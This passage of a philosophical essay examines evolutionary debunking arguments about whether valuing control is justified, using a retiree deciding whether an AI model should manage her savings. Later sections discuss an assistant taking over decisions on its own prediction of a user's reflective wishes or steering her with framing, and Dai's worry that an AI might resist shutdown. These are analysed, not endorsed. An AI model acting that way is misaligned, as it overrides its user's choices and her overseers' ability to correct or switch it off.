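Beliefs about what is good in itself are unusually vulnerable to the evolutionary argument, because people soon run out of reasons for them. Ruth can defend her belief that diversification reduces risk by pointing to data. But if someone keeps asking her why it is good that she makes her own decisions, she may end up saying that it just seems good. If selection explains why it seems good, she has nothing left to support the belief. Kahane gives the example that pain is bad in itself, a belief that is hard to support with anything more basic.

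The argument also assumes objectivism, the view that there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Kahane points out that debunkers usually rely on this assumption without saying so. Someone who rejects it can accept the whole evolutionary story without having their beliefs about value undermined. Suppose Ruth thinks that control is valuable to her ultimately because she cares about it. Selection may have caused her to care, but on her view, her caring is what makes control valuable. Asking whether selection tracked the true value of control would then be like asking whether a childhood in Liverpool led a football fan to the team that was really hers, when it is her team because she supports it.

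As Kahane notes, this has an odd consequence. If a philosopher persuaded Ruth that value was objective, she might have to give up her belief about control, even though she would have learned nothing new about control, investing or herself.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution threatens objectivism about every kind of value. She calls this view realism and defines it as the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

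She first argues that selection must have strongly influenced what people value. An animal that treated danger as a reason to approach, or felt that it should attack its young, would leave few descendants. People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might think it right to kill other men's children. If humans had evolved to be more like social insects, people might think their survival mattered only for its use to the community.

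Street thinks selection shaped unreflective tendencies to experience some things as called for, rather than the judgements themselves, and that these tendencies later influenced what people judged when they could reflect and speak. This would help connect the pigeons' preference for a side with more working keys to a person's belief that control is good in itself, since the pigeon needs only an inclination, and a person with a similar inclination may come to endorse it in words.

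A realist has to say how selection pressures relate to the independent truths about value. One option is to say that they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would reach Bermuda only by luck. If selection settled people's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about value, and each answer independently had an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be 1 in 1,024.

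People reflect on values by testing some of their value judgements against others. Street uses this point against realists, who might hope that centuries of reflection have corrected evolution's distorting influence. If selection distorted all our value judgements, the ones we use to test the others are distorted too. Ruth might defend control by connecting it with responsibility or achievement, but her beliefs about those also have causes.

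The realist can instead say that selection led people toward truths about value because knowing these truths helped them survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, value judgements were useful because they linked situations to helpful responses, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. An ancestor who felt that she should choose her own camp site would have chosen it and benefited, whether or not choosing was good in itself. The argument does not apply to beliefs about cliffs or boulders, because their truth helps explain why they were useful.

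Street thinks any good scientific explanation of our values would raise the dilemma, not just an evolutionary one, so it applies equally to values that come from culture or upbringing. That helps a debunker, who no longer has to show how much of Ruth's desire is inherited. But it also means the argument applies to everything else Ruth values.

Street rejects realism, but she doesn't conclude that nothing is worth wanting. She holds that value came into the world with creatures that valued things. On one such view she describes, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has that reason would survive testing against all her other value judgements. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment can be wrong by this standard. Ruth could also be wrong about control, but only if her belief conflicted with the rest of what she valued, so the belief's origin alone wouldn't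 make her wrong.

Some realists challenge an earlier step in the argument, the causal premise that selection fully explains what people believe about value. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, compares beliefs about value with the belief that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians believe this because they understand a proof, even though their brains evolved for other purposes. People who have trained their evolved capacities in a long tradition of moral inquiry might likewise recognise good reasons. Whether they do is partly a question for ethics, so biology alone can't establish the causal premise. Ruth could therefore reject it, but she would need to say what her good reason is.

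### Where selective debunkers draw the line

Street's argument is too broad for someone who wants to dismiss the value of control but keep the value of happiness. That person needs a reason to exempt some values from the argument, and several philosophers have offered one.

Kahane reports a suggestion by the philosopher Roger Crisp that people value accomplishment apart from the pleasure it brings only because early societies that valued it did better than others. Crisp defends hedonism in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), and accomplishment is one of the hardest cases for that view. *Hedonism* (2015), a handbook chapter, gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who reportedly refused painkillers for his jaw cancer because he wanted a clear head for his work. If Freud chose well, finishing his work seems to have mattered more than how he felt. A hedonist can reply that Freud probably enjoyed knowing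 that he could finish, and that his choice would have been foolish without that enjoyment. Many people will still feel that the work mattered in itself, and Crisp's suggestion explains why they would feel this even if it didn't.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to show which value judgements are safe from the evolutionary argument. They trust an intuition only if it can't plausibly be explained as a product of evolution or another process that doesn't track truth. They think the principle of universal benevolence, which holds that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's, passes this test. Selection would favour people who cared most about themselves, their relatives and those who might repay them, so it seems unlikely to have produced a belief in complete impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think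 people reach that belief by reasoning, an ability that helped our ancestors survive but also lets us grasp truths that don't help anyone survive. They add that leading thinkers in several religious and philosophical traditions, from Judaism to Confucianism, have arrived at similar principles.

These arguments are about accomplishment and impartiality, so the following application to control is one possible reconstruction. The belief that control is good in itself fails the test, because ancestors who chose their own camp sites usually did better than those who let others choose. Ruth's wish is also partial. She wants to decide about her own savings, and it wouldn't console her if a stranger gained the same control over his. An impartial observer who cared about people's comfort and happiness would see that she was giving up $92,400 and getting nothing for it. Once we set aside the belief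 that fails the test, every remaining consideration favours the assistant.

This argument is most useful when people have no other arguments left. Suppose one person would pay to choose a lottery, another would pay to avoid choosing, and they disagree about whether deciding is good in itself. They might have no further reasons to give each other, but an explanation of where their intuitions came from could still change their minds. But as Kahane warns, there may be a debunking explanation for each side, and a dislike of deciding also has causes.

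Crisp (2025), in a paper that reuses de Lazari-Radek and Singer's title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that their test separates beliefs so neatly. He argues that if selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, it explains pure egoism no better than pure impartiality. He also thinks that the traditions they cite mostly base kindness on roles and reciprocity rather than on an impersonal principle.

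Even so, Crisp has moved closer to their conclusion. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings throw away things of value for no reason, and another where they sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to whose good it is. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group, and concludes that value is a more secure basis for judgement than identity. This counts against Ruth if her reason for keeping the account is simply that she is Ruth, but not if she believes it is good for each person to run her own affairs, since that belief treats everyone's control alike. An impartial assistant with that belief would let Ruth and her neighbour each control their own savings.

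### The same argument against pleasure and pain

Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what that good consists of, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this ruins their strategy, because the principle gives no guidance without a theory of what makes a life go well. The obvious theory, that pleasure is good and suffering is bad, fails their test even more clearly than the belief about control does.

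If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, the belief that pain is bad should be among the first we reject. Street gives the example of an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its own bones breaking. It would soon die, and the animals that left descendants were those that hated the feeling. The evolutionary explanation of the desire for control is weaker, because the pigeons' preference was slight and may be entirely a by-product of learning.

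We can also apply the argument from origin to pleasure. People believe that pleasure is good in itself because selection favoured ancestors disposed to seek it. Selection would have produced this belief whether or not pleasure was good, and nobody can support the belief with anything more basic. If the argument defeats the belief about control, it should also defeat the belief about pleasure.

If a debunker removes the value of control from Ruth's calculation, only the money counts, so the assistant should take the account. But the money is worth having only for what it brings, such as good food, a warm house and fewer worries. If the same argument removes the value of those things too, neither option has any value, and the assistant has no more reason to take the account than to leave it alone.

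De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none is weakened relative to the others, and we are left with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one. Kahane answers with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that they all believe in his greatness because they were brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than return to their disagreement.

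Making a discredited concern impartial doesn't justify it either. In his 2011 paper, Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that there is nothing special about his yard and he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, he gains nothing by doing more of it. Similarly, if natural selection discredits our concern for our own pleasure and our children's, extending that concern to everybody doesn't justify it.

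Kahane doubts that any familiar moral theory would survive if people gave up all the values that evolution had influenced. He speculates that they might be left with an elevated ideal of human excellence in which ordinary pleasure, pain and health mattered little. That would undermine the debunker's advice that Ruth stop worrying about who decides and enjoy her retirement, because the advice assumes that her enjoyment matters.

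### Do we know directly that pleasure is good?

The debunker's best reply is that we can see for ourselves that pleasure is good, so we don't need to trust selection about it. Katz develops this idea in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*. People can be wrong about the world when they project their feelings onto it. Someone disgusted by a harmless food, for example, may think the food itself is bad. But when she judges that her own suffering is bad, she isn't projecting the badness onto anything else, so it is hard to see how she could be mistaken. Katz suggests that debunking could therefore stop at pleasure.

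If he is right, pleasure and control differ in how Ruth could know that they are good. Her experience could be the same with a working "Approve" button as with a fake one, so if real control is better, she can't find that out by attending to her experience. But if pleasure is good because of how it feels, she can notice its goodness when she feels it. A debunker can then say that she perceives that pleasure is good but only believes that control is.

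One answer is that being certain of an experience is different from being certain of what it shows. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) describes a case in which a colleague slips Alex a drug that makes half of the people who take it hallucinate geese. Alex later sees what look like three geese in a field. He can be certain that he is having an experience of geese, but he isn't justified in believing that there are geese. Likewise, someone in agony can be certain of how it feels and that she wants it to stop. But the belief that everyone has an objective reason to stop it goes further, and selection would have made that belief feel obvious whether or not it was true.

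Katz can reply that the feeling and its badness aren't two separate things, so we can't be mistaken about whether it is bad. Street argues against this by considering patients who, after certain drugs or operations, say they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Suppose a new drug made a patient enjoy it. If "pain" means only the sensation, a realist has to say that the patient still has a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe. If "pain" means a sensation that the person dislikes, its badness depends on that person's attitude, as Street thinks all value does. A defender of control can then ask why Ruth's attitude can't make losing control of her decisions bad for her.

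A realist may accept that dislike is part of pain and still say that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about value. This seems reasonable, since a mouse can suffer without any beliefs about value. It also keeps some of the difference between pleasure and control, because the mouse dislikes something it feels, while Ruth wants something to be true that she might not be able to feel. Katz thinks desires as such give us no reasons, because people can crave worthless things.

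Because we experience pleasure directly, its value is harder for the evolutionary argument to undermine, but perhaps not immune to it. Katz allows that he may only be exchanging one evolutionary just-so story for another, and he looks to neuroscience to show whether pleasure's apparent value is a projection of our desires.

### Linking survival and value

Other realists accept that selection shaped our beliefs about value, but argue that it would have made many of them true. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, describes one such argument in order to criticise it. In this argument, ancestors who thought well-being was good tried to improve their own lives and those of their group, and so tended to survive. If well-being is also part of what makes things good, selection led them to a true belief, although it favoured the belief for other reasons. Philosophers call well-being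 a third factor because it explains both why people hold the belief and why the belief is true. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a tenable answer to Street whether a given claim about value is true or false, and that her dilemma therefore gives them no new reason to worry.

A third factor could also support the belief about control, but whether it supports control as an end or only as a means depends on the factor. Survival supports it only as a means. Ancestors who ran their own affairs tended to live longer, and living longer was good, but an ancestor who lived just as long thanks to a wise delegate would have been just as well off. To support control as an end, a realist has to suppose that running one's own affairs is itself part of well-being. On that assumption, selection favoured people who valued something that was good for them.

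The debunker disputes that assumption. In Koon's view, all third-factor replies have this flaw, including those that defend pleasure. If we set aside our intuitions about value, we have no more reason to connect goodness with well-being than with misery. Koon compares a realist who relies on those intuitions to an astrologer who says she knows her horoscopes are reliable because she read it in the stars. Whether or not Koon is right, third factors don't help a selective debunker. If we may assume that pleasure is part of well-being, a defender of control may assume the same about control.

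### Debunking as evidence about one's own reliability

Koon thinks debunking works by giving us higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we can judge a question. Alex's colleague gave him a reason to distrust his eyes without telling him whether there were geese in the field. He can't restore his trust in them by looking again. Koon therefore says people must not rely on a suspect ability when they judge whether it is reliable.

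In Koon's main example, human explorers meet an alien species that considers it wrong to enter certain regions of its planet. The aliens can't say why, except that the regions are forbidden. The explorers find large deposits of lead there and work out what probably happened. The regions once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm, so selection favoured aliens who stayed away. The thorium has since decayed into lead, but the aliens still feel they must not enter, and their philosophers have built elaborate theories about this duty. Koon thinks the aliens should stop believing in the duty once they hear the explanation, at least if they took it to be an objective fact.

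A debunker could say much the same about Ruth. Careless and selfish delegates were a danger to her ancestors, as thorium was to the aliens, and she still wants control even though her assistant is neither careless nor selfish. But Koon's target is objective morality in general, and Koon sees no good reason to treat the aliens' belief differently from our belief that other people's lives matter. The example therefore can't show that valuing control is superstitious while valuing welfare is not.

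The philosopher Katia Vavova has objected that we can't tell whether selection led us away from the truth about value unless we already know something about that truth. Koon answers with an example. Pete receives a box that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields". He has never heard of them, but the box clicks as if it were working. He then learns that its makers built it as a metronome and discarded it because it couldn't keep time. Pete should stop trusting the box, even though he has no idea what the fields are like, because a thing made for one job is usually useless for most others.

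The argument might also undermine itself, since selection presumably influenced the standards of reasoning that a debunker relies on. Koon replies that this is a problem only for a debunker who thinks those standards are objective too. Koon acknowledges that the rule about setting aside a suspect ability is a weaker point. Some philosophers reject it and let people weigh all their evidence, including how obvious something seems. That would favour pleasure over control, because hardly anything seems more obvious than that agony is bad.

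Koon usually writes as if a belief is either justified or not, but notes that philosophers normally state the underlying theory in terms of confidence. Probability makes this version exact. Let G be the claim that control is good in itself, and let B be the fact that Ruth finds it so. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in G given B should be:

P(G | B) = P(B | G) × P(G) / [P(B | G) × P(G) + P(B | not G) × P(not G)]

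Suppose Ruth would give G a probability of 30% if she set her own intuition aside. If she is 90% likely to find control good when it is good and 20% likely when it isn't, her intuition is evidence for G, and she should be about 66% confident. If selection would have made her 90% likely to find it good either way, her intuition isn't evidence for G, and she should go back to 30%. If the figures are 90% and 50%, because selection explains only part of the intuition, she should be about 44% confident. Kahane expects a "proportional lowering of justification" of this kind if selection has influenced only some of our values and we can roughly tell how much.

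Ruth's confidence doesn't fall to zero in any of these cases, because an unreliable intuition isn't evidence that its opposite is true. But 30% is generous. Koon might say that without intuitions we have hardly any reason to single out control, from countless other things, as good in itself, though the same would then be true of pleasure.

Suppose that if control is good in itself, having it for twenty years is worth as much to Ruth as another $200,000 at retirement. If she is 66% confident that it is good in itself, control is worth about $132,000 to her on average, which is more than her premium of about $92,400, so she keeps the account. At 30%, it is worth $60,000, and she should hand the account over. This assumes she is certain that the comfort she could buy is good. If the same argument lowers her confidence in that to 30% too, the $92,400 is worth only about $27,700 to her, and she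 should keep the account. The argument changes her decision only if it lowers her confidence in control to less than about 46% of her confidence in comfort.

Crisp's recent paper suggests another way to create such a gap. He thinks people who disagree with others as capable as themselves should generally suspend judgement. Almost everyone agrees that agony is bad, but many thoughtful people deny that deciding for oneself is good apart from its results. Ruth might therefore have to lower her confidence in the value of control more than her confidence in the value of comfort. But this argument depends on the disagreement, so it would be just as strong if nobody knew how the desire for control had evolved.

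## What would survive informed reflection

On a simpler view than the argument from origin, the origin of a desire counts against it only if knowing that origin would change what the person wants. After reading about the pigeons, the camp sites and the learning mechanism, Ruth might stop caring who picks her investments, or she might still care. A desire passes this view's test if it survives informed reflection, which means thinking it over with full and vivid knowledge of the facts, including where it came from. The test doesn't assume that value is objective, so even someone who rejects objectivism can use it.

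### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Silverstein borrowed the theory of how happiness trains desires from Richard Brandt, who worked out a detailed version of this test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett sets out its definitions in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The test is for things people want for their own sake, so Ruth first checks that she still wants to decide when she ignores the consequences of deciding. Then she collects the relevant facts, such as the assistant's record, the $92,400 and the evolutionary history. She goes over them repeatedly, as vividly as she can, at moments when they bear on what she wants, such as when she is about to buy a fund. Her desire is irrational if this would extinguish it, and rational if it would not.

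Brandt called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't a treatment therapists offer. He allowed only facts and logic to influence the desire, and ruled out prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. An assistant that told Ruth sensible people let go of their accounts would break these rules.

In Brandt's view, facts can weaken a desire because people learn many desires by association and can unlearn them. Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt's most important method is discrimination, in which a person reminds herself how one thing differs from others like it. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of an infant who associates condensed milk with being cared for, and who as an adult craves it so much that she neglects her friends. Reflecting that milk and affection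 are different might cure her. Ruth may have learned to associate control with safety in the same way, and she could remind herself that with this assistant she can be safe without having control.

Brandt realised that this could discredit too many desires, since people could pick apart the associations behind almost anything they have learned to like. He mentioned Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper objects that any claim about what "would actually" happen is still a guess about an imaginary case. To find out, we would have to put people through the procedure and see what they wanted afterwards.

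### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt described four kinds of desire that he expected reflection to weaken. One kind depends on false beliefs. In Piper's example, someone wants to become a stockbroker because she thinks her parents want her to be financially secure, then learns that they care more about whether she is happy. Ben's wish to pick his own investments is at least partly of this kind, because he overrates his skill. Ruth's doesn't depend on a false belief, and some well-informed participants in the experiments on control premiums also kept paying for control.

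Other desires come from advertising or culture instead of experience. Someone might dislike the idea of a low-prestige job, for example, but find it satisfying in practice. Ruth may have picked up the idea that capable adults manage their own money from her family or from brokers' advertisements. But she has plenty of experience of deciding for herself and none of letting a skilled and honest assistant do it, so if she is making this kind of mistake, it is more likely to be in her aversion to delegating. She could test that aversion by handing over the account for a year.

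People also generalise from untypical cases, like someone who fears all dogs because one bit her. If Ruth's uncle lost his savings to a crooked adviser, she might distrust every delegate, and dwelling on how that adviser differs from her assistant should help. An evolved wariness of delegates is harder to criticise in this way, because it may have been sound for most delegates, and the assistant is the untypical one.

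Severe early deprivation is the explanation that most directly fits the desire for control. Brandt thought that a powerless child might grow up driven to accumulate power, as a poor child might grow up driven to accumulate money. Suppose Ruth's father decided everything for her until she left home. If she reflected that nobody can treat her like that now, her need to run her own account might fade. Piper doubts that such desires would disappear. Remembering early poverty may make a rich person prouder of her wealth, or her desire for money may be too deep in her character to remove. Deprivation can also teach people something true. Someone who has gone hungry knows better than most how bad hunger is, and Ruth may likewise know what it is like to have no say.

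All four are mistakes that people pick up during their lives, so it isn't obvious what the test implies for an inborn desire. Brandt accepted that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and he classed these as rational. An inborn liking for control that reflection couldn't shift would pass for the same reason. Sennett thinks this makes the test too easy. An alcoholic who has lost his family and his job, and who knows exactly why, may still crave drink, and his craving would then count as rational too.

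Passing the test is therefore a weak endorsement. By "rational", Brandt meant only that having the desire isn't irrational. Sennett suggests a stricter classification, in which a desire is irrational if the facts would weaken it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and neither if they would leave it unchanged. Ruth's desire would then be rational only if reflection made it stronger. That could happen if, for example, she learned that caring about control had protected her from her interfering sister.

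### Does knowing the origin weaken the desire?

Brandt's test depends on a prediction about what people would want, and nobody seems to have checked that prediction for the desire for control. Checking it would mean telling people how the desire arose and then measuring whether it weakened. The participants who paid to choose knew the odds, but they hadn't been told how their desire for control arose.

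Research on other attitudes gives mixed evidence about whether they change when people learn what influenced them. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied when it rained, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather, apparently because they then blamed the rain for their mood. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of mood on such answers. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people what medical care they would want at the end of their lives, on a form with some options preselected. These options swayed people's choices even when the researchers told them about the influence. A lifelong desire for control is very different from a passing mood or a preselected option on a form, so these findings may not apply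 to it.

A direct test could measure how much people would pay to choose between two equally attractive lotteries, before and after several weeks of reading. One group would read and think about how the desire for control may have evolved, a second would read about something unrelated, and a third would read that people arrive at the desire by careful reasoning. If the third group also became willing to pay less, the participants were probably just responding to a hint that the researchers expected them to change.

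### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton, the other philosopher whose psychology Silverstein used, asks a slightly different question. Metapsychology's review of his essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes the thought experiment. We give an ordinary person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which turns him into A+. Then we ask A+ what he would want A to want.

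This matters for Ruth because a fully informed Ruth would be a superb investor, with an excellent reason to pick her own funds that the real Ruth doesn't share. The informed Ruth's choices for herself are therefore a poor guide for the real Ruth, though her advice might be a good one. Railton relies on a better-informed version of the same person, not an independent judge, because he ties reasons for action to a person's own ends. Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* that it would be hard to make sense of someone who sincerely claimed to have certain ends but denied that they gave him any grounds for acting. If the informed Ruth would want the real Ruth to go on wanting control, then control is good for the real Ruth on this account, however the desire evolved.

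Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, distinguishes two ways in which an adviser might learn what different lives are like. Ruth's adviser would need to know what it is like to spend twenty years making her own decisions and what it is like to spend them with the assistant in charge. If the adviser lives one life after the other, her memories of the first affect the second, and giving up control after twenty years is not the same as never having had it. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she may have two conflicting verdicts, each from a person shaped by that life. Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. Somebody who knew what every life Ruth might lead was like would be so unlike Ruth that Ruth might have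 no reason to take that person's advice.

Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People compare careers and homes well enough without living every alternative, and a rough comparison might be enough here too. One commenter on the summary adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. There would then be no fact about whether Ruth should want control, and neither the debunker nor the defender could appeal to her informed self.

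Even a competent adviser might not be able to pass on what she knew. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so the advice is limited to what the adviser could reliably convey. If the informed Ruth knew that delegating was better but couldn't convey her reasons, she couldn't reasonably want the real Ruth to lose interest in control. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either makes it hard to explain why the advice should have any authority or becomes circular. For instance, if Ruth should listen because her adviser knows what is good for her, we must already have some idea of what is good for her.

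David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks our responses make things valuable should care whether those responses are well informed. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were always whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if control is good for Ruth because she wants it, it is unclear why her informed wishes should count for more than her present ones. One answer is that Ruth doesn't want to act on mistakes. But then information matters because she cares about it, and she might care more about deciding for herself.

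### Losing control and ceasing to want it

Besides wanting control when they shouldn't, people can fail to want it when they should. The philosopher Jon Elster described this mistake in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called the result an adaptive preference, one that a person forms without noticing, to match what is possible. If the assistant had taken over Ruth's account ten years ago and she couldn't get it back, her claim that she never really cared about it might reflect an adaptive preference.

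Such a preference could easily survive Brandt's test, because it doesn't have to involve any false belief about the assistant or the money. She could go over the facts every day and remain content. Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty and wives dominated by their husbands. They may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because constant longing would be unbearable, so their contentment doesn't show that they have enough.

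Some changes of this kind come from learning rather than sour grapes. A woman who gives up driving at eighty may discover that she likes taking taxis. Elster thought we could often tell learning from adaptation by restoring the lost option. If the woman got her licence back and still preferred taxis, she had learned something about them, but if she went straight back to driving, her preference had only followed her circumstances. To apply this test to Ruth, the assistant would have to return the account without pressure and give her time to get used to having it. Surveys of satisfied users who cannot take back control would be much weaker evidence that control had never mattered to them.

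Elster also noticed that some people want things more because they can't have them. If Ruth has resented the assistant ever since it asked for her account, she may lose interest in controlling it once she is sure that nobody will take it. That would support the debunker's case, but she could discover it only while the decision was still hers.

### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a superintelligent AI should reflect on everyone's behalf. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.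 Yudkowsky meant this arrangement as a starting point that could be replaced in line with people's extrapolated wishes.

He expects the extrapolation to go wrong in several ways. A person's volition can be unpredictable, which he calls spread, or contradictory, which he calls muddle. It can also be distant from her present self, meaning that it would be hard to explain to her. The distance is short if Ruth would drop her desire for control after one conversation, but long if she would first have to become someone whose reasons she can't now understand. When the distance is long, the AI should be much slower to act on the result.

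Suppose the extrapolation shows that 60% of people would lose their desire for control and 40% would keep it. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to leave options open where it can't predict what people will decide. Under these rules, the 40% could probably stop the AI from running everyone's affairs but couldn't make the others run their own. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, likewise limits the AI to what most extrapolated people would predictably want.

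People who still wanted control after reflection would have no guarantee of getting it. Later in his essay, Yudkowsky says that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting process, and he admits that a majority could vote to disenfranchise a minority. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, objected that a minority should at least have power over themselves, which is all that Ruth asks for. Yudkowsky answered that writing this in would commit humanity to libertarianism on the programmers' authority. He argued that a collective process could later grant everyone individual control, but a process that began with individual control could never be undone. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would add a bill of rights.

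### Christiano and Dai on staying in control

Respecting people's wish for control could also reduce their influence over the future, if they are competing with AIs that don't share their goals. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the idea that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain similar influence, and could decide later how to use it.

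Christiano lists eleven ways this assumption could fail, one of which is that people care about things other than influence. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests all of them in the future and people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers.

In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do much worse than one that understands their goals and directly plans how to achieve them, especially when hostile AIs can exploit the mistakes. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that her opponent is taking better positions, but she can't stop it unless she lets her own AI choose all her moves.

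Ruth's figures show how much could be at stake. Suppose an unaligned AI begins with 1% of the world's wealth and earns 5% a year, while people earn 4% on the other 99% because they insist on deciding for themselves. If neither side spends anything, after t years the ratio of the AI's wealth to theirs is:

AI's wealth / people's wealth = (1/99) × (1.05/1.04)^t

The AI has only 1.2% of the total after twenty years, but half after about 480. Unlike the loss in Christiano's example, this one keeps growing. If the desire for control is a mistake, an AI that respects it could deprive humanity of most of its future. Otherwise, an AI that overrides it wins the competition by taking away something people wanted to keep.

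Christiano replies that his AI, if told to "start a car company", would act on something more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company. It would be guided by the preferences people would have on reflection. People often can't tell whether they are in control of a complicated situation, so an AI that tries to keep them in control has to use the idea of control they would accept after thinking about it. Such an AI could leave its user the final say and still plan as well as its competitors.

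Dai warns that if Christiano's AI concluded that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when she tried to turn it off. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Christiano accepts that people's reflective preferences might turn out to be against corrigibility, and says we may want to enforce it anyway as a safeguard. Ruth could then shut the AI down even if it predicted that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running.

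### Who does the reflecting?

Dai's off switch shows why informed reflection can't straightforwardly settle whether an AI may take over someone's decisions. Suppose the assistant predicts that Ruth would give up the account after a year of reflection, and takes the account now. It has decided which facts matter, how she would respond to them and when she would have thought enough. If she wants to make up her own mind about what she values, the assistant has overruled that wish to find out whether it deserves respect. She also can't easily check the prediction, because the year of reflection that would have tested it never happens.

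A defender of delegated reflection can answer that predicting a choice is different from making it. A waiter who knows what a regular customer will order hasn't ordered for her, as long as he waits for her to speak. Waiting would cost Ruth little. If she reflects for a year before handing over the account, she will have about $5,000 less at retirement than if the assistant had taken it at once. The defender's answer is more persuasive in an emergency, when there is no time for a year of reflection.

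Yudkowsky would say the result still comes from Ruth, because the AI extrapolates her own mind. If people would object to having their wishes extrapolated, the AI should discover this and replace itself or shut down. But this safeguard depends on the same predictions people might distrust, so Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a human who would look at the outcome and say only yes or no. He also thinks a human friend should stop once Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to run one another's lives. He doesn't extend this rule to powerful AIs, since granting a wish that will kill Fred is hardly better than murdering him. But that reason doesn't apply to Ruth, who has heard the argument and whose wish won't kill her.

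Yudkowsky doesn't want people to hand over their thinking. He says an AI of this kind shouldn't argue with humanity or even display its reasoning, because people who consulted their extrapolated selves about everything would have no other way to answer a question. He wants to make his own decisions so he can "grow up and vote".

Christiano suggests that an AI could avoid much of the problem by not trying to complete the reflection. He thinks it is better to get into a good position and ask someone later what she values than to estimate her values and optimise for them. But her answer may depend on how the AI behaves in the meantime. If it runs Ruth's affairs for twenty years before it asks, she may have adapted her preferences to that, like Elster's fox. It would do better to ask while she is still used to making decisions.

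Ruth could also authorise the assistant to reflect for her, as she might ask a doctor to choose a treatment. Every decision has to start from what a person wants at the time, so she can't be required to reflect first on whether to delegate, then on whether that reflection was good enough, and so on. Her permission would make the delegation her own choice, though it would mean less if the assistant had talked her into it.

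If she prefers to do the thinking herself, the assistant can supply the facts, but even under Brandt's rules it would have a lot of influence. It could describe the $92,400 as twenty years of holidays, or as protection against watching her savings fall in a crash and being unable to sell. Both descriptions could be accurate and vivid, but they would push her in opposite directions. A second assistant could make the opposite case, but somebody would still have to decide when she had heard enough. The assistant would be making the decision for her if it answered every refusal with another month of facts and ended the discussion at her first yes.

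## What an AI should do when it cannot tell a means from an end

To avoid influencing Ruth's answer, an assistant could record every financial decision she makes for years and infer what she wants from them, instead of asking her. It would first have to assume something about how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour can't reveal what a person wants without such an assumption.

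### Why the same behaviour fits different wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which gives how much she wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, the action she would take in each possible situation:

p(R) = π

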